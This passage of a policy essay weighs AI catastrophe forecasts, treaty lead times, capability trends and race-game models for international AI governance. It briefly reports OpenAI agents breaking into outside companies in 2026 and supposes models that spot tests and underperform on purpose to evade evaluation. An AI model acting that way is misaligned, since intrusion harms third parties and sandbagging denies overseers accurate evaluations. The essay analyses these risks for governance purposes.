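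*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel in May and June of that year. It kept the threshold of 10% of humanity but asked for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI in 2030 matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures are 1% and 10%. With rapid progress, experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI and the remaining third to nuclear war, pandemics and everything else combined. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%.

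Other updates use different thresholds and are easy to misread. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nothing changes, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But an outcome could qualify as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina would have met), or serious enough damage to something like democracy. These estimates could well be right even if no AI catastrophe came close to killing 800 million people.

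*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports similar forecasts for nuclear weapons. The median estimate of the chance that a nuclear disaster kills at least 10 million people by 2045 was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for AI too. The participants also thought that six practical policies, such as a crisis communications network, would together halve the nuclear risk. A similar estimate of how much policies would reduce the risk from AI would be very useful to governments.

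These numbers are opinions that vary with the wording of the question, the threshold and who is asked, so they cannot establish that AI is, for instance, 1.5 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. They are more useful for checking whether the disagreement should change what governments do. Even at the superforecasters' 2.13%, the expected toll of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is at least 17 million deaths, and a government would not normally ignore a danger of that size if it could do something about it. One sceptic in the 2023 project said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Anyone who rejects premise 1 on grounds of probability has to believe that the figure is far below even the sceptical forecasts, or that such figures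 are meaningless.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Some critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, say that these probability estimates are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is probably the best case against the whole idea of an AI catastrophe. They argue that a sound probability comes either from past frequencies or from a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for existential risk from AI. They consider AI important, and class it as a normal technology alongside electricity and the internet. But they think people can stay in control of it, as they have of other powerful tools, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

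They expect AI's effects to take decades, because building useful products with a new method takes much longer than inventing it, and getting organisations to change how they work takes longer still. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. A hospital or an electricity grid operator will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has worked well on smaller ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those smaller tasks, so it would not be given the important decisions.

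Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power. A very capable system can do only what its permissions and surroundings allow. Engineers have long limited what complex systems can do through monitoring, audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, and they will have AI tools to help. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception by a model as an engineering problem to find and fix, not a reason to expect a sudden revolt.

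"AI as Normal Technology" treats misuse as a serious risk but doubts that developers can prevent it by making models safe. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is an advertisement or a fraud. The paper therefore recommends relying mostly on other defences: email filters, software that defenders have already searched for flaws, and better protection against pandemics, which would be worth having anyway.

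Much of this is convincing, and some of the events of 2026 fit it well. The UN's scientific panel found that OpenAI's agents got as far as they did partly because basic cybersecurity had been neglected, which is an ordinary failure with an ordinary remedy. But the finding also counts against the essay, which relies on organisations taking ordinary precautions, since one of the richest AI companies in the world had not taken them. Slow adoption did not help either, because the agents were running inside the company that built them, with no cautious hospital or regulator in between. Developers are always the first to use a new model, and they have the least reason to wait.

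The idea that systems must earn trust before they get power also has a weakness, because it works only if behaviour in small jobs predicts behaviour in large ones. A model that can tell a test from real use may pass every trial and still behave differently later. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that engineers can look for this and correct it. Perhaps they can, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that one of the leading companies could not yet do so reliably in mid-2026. Much of the argument about loss of control depends on whether such checks will improve as quickly as the models.

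Slow adoption is even less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker does not need a cautious institution's permission or years of reorganisation to use AI. Better defences are the right answer to many attacks, since a company can repair its software in days. A new disease is harder to defend against. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed remarkably fast, took most of a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay may be strongest in its general picture of AI as a very important technology of a familiar kind. Many forecasters share that view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts judged how important AI would be by 2040 and gave the most weight, 35%, to the level of electricity. But they also gave 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to that of the arrival of human beings. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right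 about the most likely future, governments would still have to consider the roughly one-in-three chance of something bigger. Something bigger would not necessarily be a disaster, since agriculture did not wipe out humanity, but the chance of it is a reason not to base all planning on AI being normal.

### Demonstrated, measured and inferred dangers

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe nuclear governance as a response to those bombings and note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not yet caused mass deaths. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature measurements and a physical explanation that fits them. People who warn of an AI catastrophe rely on a growing number of smaller failures and an argument about where these could lead.

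The difference is smaller for a global nuclear catastrophe than for a single bomb. Nobody has fought a war with thousands of warheads, and models of nuclear winter remain untested. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some participants in the tournament thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that a worldwide nuclear war would. They also disagreed about how often nuclear catastrophes happen, with some counting none in 77 years and others counting the bombings of 1945 as one or two. One team reported that this choice alone could change the estimate tenfold or more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) adds that nobody can be sure a limited nuclear exchange would stay limited, since that depends on how people behave.

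The probability of a nuclear catastrophe, like that of an AI catastrophe, is a matter of judgement. If AI forecasts are worthless because there are no past cases to count, then so are most nuclear forecasts, yet hardly anyone concludes from this that nuclear war is safe to ignore.

Nuclear physicists had a good theory of the nucleus, which let them predict the danger of a bomb before one existed. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a fairly small lump of uranium-235 would explode with enormous force, and they warned of the radiation that would follow. They badly underestimated the amount of uranium needed but were right about the rest, and the British government took them seriously more than five years before the first test. Nobody has a comparable theory of trained AI models that would predict what goals a model will end up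 with, or how capable it must be before its overseers can no longer stop it.

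## Whether it is too early for an international response

Governments that write rules for frontier AI today have no theory like Frisch and Peierls's to guide them and could easily aim the rules at the wrong thing. Many people conclude that governments should wait. Others reply that international agreements take so long that governments that wait for a clear danger will act too late.

### The case for waiting

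In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. In 1905, for example, a government could have steered the car industry in almost any direction, but nobody knew that cars would lead to smog and suburbs. By 1965 the problems were well known, but people had already built their cities around the car. People who want to wait on AI stress the first part of the dilemma, that the need for change cannot be foreseen early on.

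Early rules may target the wrong thing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. About a year later, developers were also getting large gains by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answered, and the threshold did not count that extra computation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of progress, two of which (longer reasoning and better software around the model) come after training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 with a signature, but a treaty containing the same threshold would have been much harder to change.

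Early rules could also protect the leading companies. If every developer must pay for the same audits and licences, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up may not be able to. But this depends on the rule. A limit on the size of training runs would restrict the leaders first and let the others catch up.

Another worry is that nobody will be able to undo a mistaken treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental treaties from 1922 to 2017 and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Mostly they provide for a single country to leave. Powerful countries do leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has used the Paris Agreement's exit clause twice. A bad AI treaty would probably not bind a great power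 for long, but it could remain in force for decades.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators would have to answer technical questions that have no good answers yet, and that some may never have any. The current lack of answers is a good reason for governments to wait, but if some answers never come, governments that wait for them will never act.

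*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally for acting on incomplete evidence. In complex systems, the information regulators want may arrive only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. Costs often multiply with delay, so acting late can be orders of magnitude more expensive than acting early. Epidemics certainly work this way. People disagree about whether AI does, although *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

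Governments that want better evidence before they decide will also have to arrange to get it, because waiting alone produces less than they might expect. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

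### How long agreements take

The reply to the objection depends on how long governments need to respond. The table counts time from the atomic bombings of August 1945 for the nuclear cases and, for the ozone case, from the May 1985 paper in which British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

| From | To | Years until adopted or opened for signature | Years until in force |
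|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | IAEA statute, 1956 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| Ozone hole paper, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The nuclear and climate threats both grew while governments negotiated. After the United States, four more countries tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between the climate convention and the Paris Agreement.

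The Montreal Protocol suggests that governments can move quickly once the evidence is in, but its lead time seems short partly because it is counted from the publication of the ozone hole paper. Counted from 1974, when chemists had already warned about the gases, it was thirteen years. Governments had also signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, two months before the paper came out. The treaty set no binding limits on the gases, but it meant diplomats already had a forum and years of preparation when the ozone hole was reported.

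The table may also make diplomacy look faster than it is, because it includes only agreements that governments reached. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but no agreement followed.

### How fast AI is moving

Kinniment and colleagues reported a task length of 27 hours for public models, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about ten-thousandfold in four years, roughly the time the Montreal Protocol needed to come into force. The trend may not last that long. But even if the doubling time returned to its earlier average of seven months, task length would grow more than a hundredfold in four years, to about a year and a half of full-time work for a skilled person.

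Fast progress strengthens both the case for acting now, because governments have less time, and the case for waiting, because whatever they write will soon be out of date.

The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, the length of the tasks models can complete grows by that factor in a little over four months, so even an error that large would give governments little extra time.

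Some of the earlier growth in AI time horizons was relatively easy to achieve. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the best models had passed that easier range by early 2025, and growth has since sped up.

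A more serious doubt is whether progress in software carries over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. In METR's November tests, the models did worse on work that needs judgment. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of these useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

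*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. The growth rate matters more than this gap, because at METR's pace task lengths would grow 33-fold in about eighteen months. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, governments have much more time than the benchmarks suggest.

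Forecasters differ by decades on when AI will outperform human professionals. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system on the market would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that this had happened. Assuming that they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

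In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect something comparable far sooner. All of them think that, unless somebody deliberately slows things down, 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance by November. The group now believes the model was wrong, and perhaps it was, but the new forecast depends heavily on the study whose best evidence Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't really check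 it.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 models would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model managing 3.1-hour tasks at that rate.

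*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, concludes that every group of forecasters has brought its dates forward in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. These revisions are a reason to take dates before 2050 seriously, but a weaker one than they seem, because forecasters' errors were mostly about benchmarks. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now.

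### When waiting is safe

An agreement can prevent a danger only if it is in force before the danger arrives. So:

latest safe start = year of danger − years needed to bring an agreement into force

The next table applies this to three forecast dates: 2027 from Lifland and colleagues, and 2039 and 2050 from the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The lead times are those in the earlier table, rounded to whole years.

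| Latest safe start | As fast as the Montreal Protocol (4 years) | As fast as the IAEA (12 years) | As slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty or Paris (25 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger in 2027 | 2023 | 2015 | 2002 |
| Danger in 2039 | 2035 | 2027 | 2014 |
| Danger in 2050 | 2046 | 2038 | 2025 |

People who agree entirely about AI can still disagree about whether governments should act now, because they expect international negotiations to take different amounts of time. If two people expect the danger in 2050, the one who thinks governments can repeat what they did for ozone may conclude that talks can wait twenty years, while the one who expects talks as slow as those on climate would conclude that the deadline for starting them has just passed.

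If the danger comes in 2027, every date in the row has passed. Very short timelines weaken the case for an ordinary treaty, which would arrive too late to help, although they are usually thought to strengthen the case for a treaty. Lifland and colleagues therefore want companies to begin with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

None of the three dates is the date of a catastrophe, and AI that outperforms good professionals at all their desk work may never cause one. But helping someone make a pathogen requires far less capability, so misuse could become a serious danger well before 2039. The survey's definition may also be met only some time after such AI first exists, because it requires a product on the market and a majority of the panel to agree that it qualifies.

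Governments do not know which row of the table applies. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance that such AI will exist by 2039. The mayor in Ord's volcano example faced the same odds. If talks took as long as those that created the IAEA, governments would need to start in 2027 to be ready by 2039. Opening talks requires little compared with most things governments do about risks of that size.

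The objection about ignorance applies mainly to detailed rules, so governments could still open talks early to allow for the lead times. The ozone negotiators sensibly set up a framework while the science was uncertain and agreed on numerical limits later.

### Testing and incident reports

Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* describes him as favouring governance that adapts to new evidence, which works best when decisions are easy to reverse. Testing advanced models and reporting serious incidents fit this well. They give some warning if the danger is real, and a few years of good tests are the best way to show that it isn't, if that is the case. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued against rushing to write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and also announced a government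 institute to test AI.

Governments can agree on reporting quickly, though for nuclear accidents it took a disaster to get them to do it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, and Swedish monitors picked up the fallout first. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross borders, and it took effect a month after that.

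These measures would impose only a small burden, but they have drawbacks. Anthropic said it made its redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers, and an international testing body would face the same problem with every report it published. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that any such body will struggle to hire the experts it needs.

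Incident reports are also hard to interpret. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But it is often unclear whether to blame the system, its user or its manufacturer. A year with few incidents would be only weak evidence that more powerful systems will be safe.

The larger problem is that testing and reporting don't stop anything. If a test finds a dangerous ability and governments haven't already agreed on a response, they will only then begin negotiating one. The fastest case in the table took nearly four years to get from alarm to binding rules.

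### Agreements that tighten when a capability appears

Governments could instead agree now on limits that take effect only if a model shows a particular ability. Finke's examples include AI that can copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks of a given difficulty on its own, or do a large share of today's mental work. Sceptics would give up little by signing, since they doubt the limits will ever apply, and people who are worried would have a response ready when they need it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that red lines and bans have historically been more effective, but that somebody has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent.

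Such an agreement has to trigger early enough for governments to act. Suppose they measured the ability by task length and set the trigger at a tenth of the level they considered dangerous. Models would reach that level twelve months after the trigger at the current pace METR reports, and in just under two years at the older pace. Officials would have to run the tests, argue about the results and impose the limits within that time. A measurement error of the size that ErnestScribbler describes could use up four months, and a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms could use up more. So governments would have to agree on the details of the response before the trigger is reached.

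Finke doubts that this can work yet, because nobody has defined capability levels in a way that developers can't game, and states would disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Finke therefore proposes starting with a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and creating a new organisation to work out the conditions for raising it. Governments would have five years to agree on those conditions and could extend the deadline by two years. A country could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The ozone negotiators left binding limits until later, but Finke argues against copying them because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential.

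This solves the timing problem, but it is open to the objection that rules come too early, because governments would limit AI before deciding what would make it safe to continue. Finke accepts that the ceiling would also be a crude limit, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath it. The ceiling may still be worthwhile to someone who expects danger within ten years, but someone who expects it in 2065 would be giving up decades of benefits for very little.

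Limits tied to a capability answer the objection better, but only if the tests are reliable, and current tests are not very reliable. Testing is therefore the most urgent of these measures, and the one that people who want to wait have least reason to oppose. The objection is still a good argument against detailed and permanent limits on AI today, but a poor one against testing models, reporting incidents or starting to negotiate what should happen if a test goes badly.

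## Whether the risk requires states to act together

A government can test AI models and collect incident reports without anyone else's agreement, but limiting development alone is harder. People who accept premise 3 think separate national limits would leave too much of the danger in place, because the harm would cross borders and a state that slows down alone may fall behind one that does not.

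The harm could cross borders. A pathogen released in one country can infect people everywhere, and software travels faster. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies in 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and could have reached a company in Brazil just as easily. A government that counts only its own citizens will also do less to prevent a catastrophe than people elsewhere would want, but this is a weak argument for joint action. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, at the same rate in every country, would kill more than 30 million Americans. Preventing those deaths is reason enough for the American government to act on its own.

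The argument about losing ground is stronger, and AI companies' own staff make it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. According to Axios, they accept that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Congress could require all American companies to slow down at once, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China.

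### A game between two states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses whether to develop AGI carefully or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The first to develop it receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance drops to x. Racing by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, because the danger is shared.

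A country that races against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the outcome depends on whether c is smaller or larger than 2. The table gives the first country's payoff and then the second's.

| Invented figures | Racing costs each country 1 | Racing costs each country 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
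| Only the second races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Only the first races | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a country gets 7 by racing and 6 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

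With a cost of 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. A country facing a careful rival now prefers to be careful too, since it gets 6 instead of 5. But if it expects the rival to race, it should still race, since it gets 3 instead of 1. Both careful development and racing are stable, and the countries have to settle on careful development, which is better for both.

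The prize and the speed of development are the same in both columns. Only the expected loss differs, and it depends on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. If each country would lose 30 in a catastrophe, a 3.3% chance of one gives the left-hand column and a 10% chance gives the right-hand column. The game changes when the probability reaches about 6.7%.

In a stag hunt, each country also needs some confidence that the other will be careful. With these figures, being careful is the better choice if the chance that the rival is careful exceeds 2/c, so a government that fears a higher cost, c, needs less confidence in its rival. It needs to be two-thirds sure if the cost is 3, but only 20% sure if the cost is 10.

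However, one government's fear is not enough to prevent a race. If the first country rates the danger at 3 and the second rates it at 1, the second will race whatever the first does. The first can predict this, so it will race too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way, but they admit that real governments may not. Shared scientific assessments could therefore matter a good deal, even if they set no rules.

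*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler game in which nobody builds the dangerous system if both sides pause. The game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad the disaster would be. The threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Fear of coming second does not affect this threshold, because a rival that has paused cannot win. It does matter in Abraham and colleagues' game, where careful countries are still building AGI and one of them will finish first. On this point, at least, a complete halt would be easier to sustain than a slowdown. The essay's argument is weakest on W, because a leader who expects AI to abolish death from old age may value winning very highly, as one commenter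 pointed out, which would raise the threshold.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking, would be in a state's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of experts. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

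- If losing control would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, either a joint pause or a joint race is stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other does not.

If one state is far ahead, it can afford to pause, but the state behind will race to overtake it unless losing control would cost more than about 4.2 times the prize. This matters because the United States has a lead. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls and the 2023 summit as evidence. The polls show what the public thinks, which may differ from what presidents and generals think. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,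 which has campaigned for such a moratorium.)

In all these games, the players choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes more likely as the leading company gets further ahead of that research. At low risk, only racing is stable, and at intermediate risk either racing or restraint can last. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, because a company that pauses can see whether its rival presses on and can respond, and the rival does not want the disaster either. This is more hopeful than the stag hunt, in which mutual racing always remains possible. But it depends on each company being able to see what the other has built. If companies keep new capabilities secret for a while, one that cheats can build a larger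 lead before its rival reacts, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but both countries have far more experience than companies at keeping secrets.

Root (2026) also finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that adding risks that accumulate over time to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These models can't show what governments believe, but they do show that the claim "every state has to race" holds only if the danger is small compared with the prize. Yet the people who make this claim often describe the danger as enormous.

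### Best effort, weakest link or total effort

How many states have to cooperate depends on the kind of problem. In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three kinds of global problem, which Anomaly's review of the book (2009) explains with examples. One capable country can solve a "single best effort" problem, such as deflecting an asteroid, for everyone. A "weakest link" problem, such as eradicating polio, needs every country, because the virus can spread again from the last place it survives. An "aggregate effort" problem, such as climate change, depends on countries' combined effort, so most must contribute, but small ones like Monaco can stay out because their emissions make no real difference.

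Climate change is the standard aggregate problem. The spread of nuclear weapons is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one new nuclear state can endanger its neighbours however well other states behave, but it is less strict than polio eradication. Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have nuclear weapons, yet the treaty is still worth having because dozens more might have built them without it. Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do. This may describe both nuclear weapons and limits on AI better than any of the three other categories.

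People disagree about where to put frontier AI because they disagree about how the danger works.

| If this is true | Kind of problem | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| One uncontrolled or openly released model could endanger everyone | Weakest link | Every state where someone could build it |
| The first safe and very powerful AI could protect everyone from later ones | Single best effort | The leading state |
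| Risk rises with the total amount of careless development | Aggregate effort | The states with the largest AI industries |

The essay on the prisoner's dilemma assumes the case in the second row, where whoever builds superintelligence first can stop or defeat anyone else's. In a reply to a commenter, its author accepts that the game would change if an AI built by the losing side could also cause the disaster, and that if the risk were high enough, each side would do best to pause regardless of what the other did.

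AI policy probably contains problems of all three kinds. Finding a reliable method for controlling AI systems would be a single-best-effort problem, because one laboratory could find it and publish it for everyone. Publishing the weights of a model that can help make pathogens is a clear weakest-link problem, because one developer can undo the caution of all the others. But so far the weakest link is one of a handful of countries, because hardly any others can build such a model.

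### National law, or a deal among a few states

This gives supporters of national law a good argument. American companies make the strongest models, so an American law would cover the frontier today. American courts and police could enforce it, and it would not need China's agreement. It might also slow other countries down, because many of them learn from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model.

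Governments would rely heavily on national law under any arrangement. But if the American lead is seven months, an American limit on capability would delay the dangerous models by roughly seven months, or somewhat longer if the followers slow down too. After that, the United States would have to lift the limit or let others take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, makes this objection to a moratorium by one country, warning that it would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.). So national law seems to be enough for standards that cost companies little, such as testing and security, but much less adequate for limits that hold back the leaders.

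A deal among the few states that host leading developers would cover the rest of the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. AI chips also have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each kind of nuclear good under international controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield proposes that states first regulate their own developers, then create an international agency to check the national systems, and finally sell advanced chips only to states that pass.

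In Belfield's plan, the United States and its allies would also build frontier AI together, and agreements with adversaries would come last. A deal among allies is easier to reach, but it leaves out the rival that makes it risky for one country to hold back alone. Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford, told Henshall in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) that there were real reasons to doubt that controls on chip exports would be enough. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated on non-proliferation while on terrible terms. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, was less hopeful. He said American diplomats believed that China habitually put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris.

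An agreement among a small group would also work only for a limited time, because each year of better algorithms lets more countries build a model of a given ability. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring ever larger concentrations of chips, and accepts that the plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, make those concentrations unnecessary. Starting with every country would be worse, though, because, as Roussel and colleagues expect, more players would make a stable pause harder. It would make more sense to start with the United States, China and a few others and use the time to bring in the rest. According to Anomaly, the Montreal Protocol did this well because trade sanctions made staying out expensive once enough countries had joined.

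### Binding the careful and freeing the reckless

Critics of a global agreement fear that conscientious states would keep it while others cheated, and they can cite many precedents. None of the Biological Weapons Convention's 189 parties has withdrawn, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation as Russia's president, and that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of others. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships after the First World War, but several members broke it in spirit or outright before Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. New climate targets under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, and by September only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs.

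The game table shows why critics worry about agreements. In both columns, a country does worst when it is careful while the other side races, so an agreement that lulls it into that position does harm. But reckless states are just as free to be reckless without an agreement. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement also pays only in the left-hand column, where it brings 7 instead of 6. In the right-hand column, it brings 5 instead of 6. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for states that don't believe in the danger, and a signed agreement is not much use with them. For states that do believe in it, the remaining fear is that the other side is secretly racing, so verification, the means of checking that others comply, matters most. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its record is poor evidence about agreements that have them.

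### Leading the race as the safest course

Others conclude that the safest course for a democratic country is to build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose this view, say it assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that a country's security therefore depends on who gets it first, and that other countries are racing to build it or soon will be. Supporters add that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. They also argue that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to proceed more cautiously at the most dangerous moment, while a country that is behind could not.

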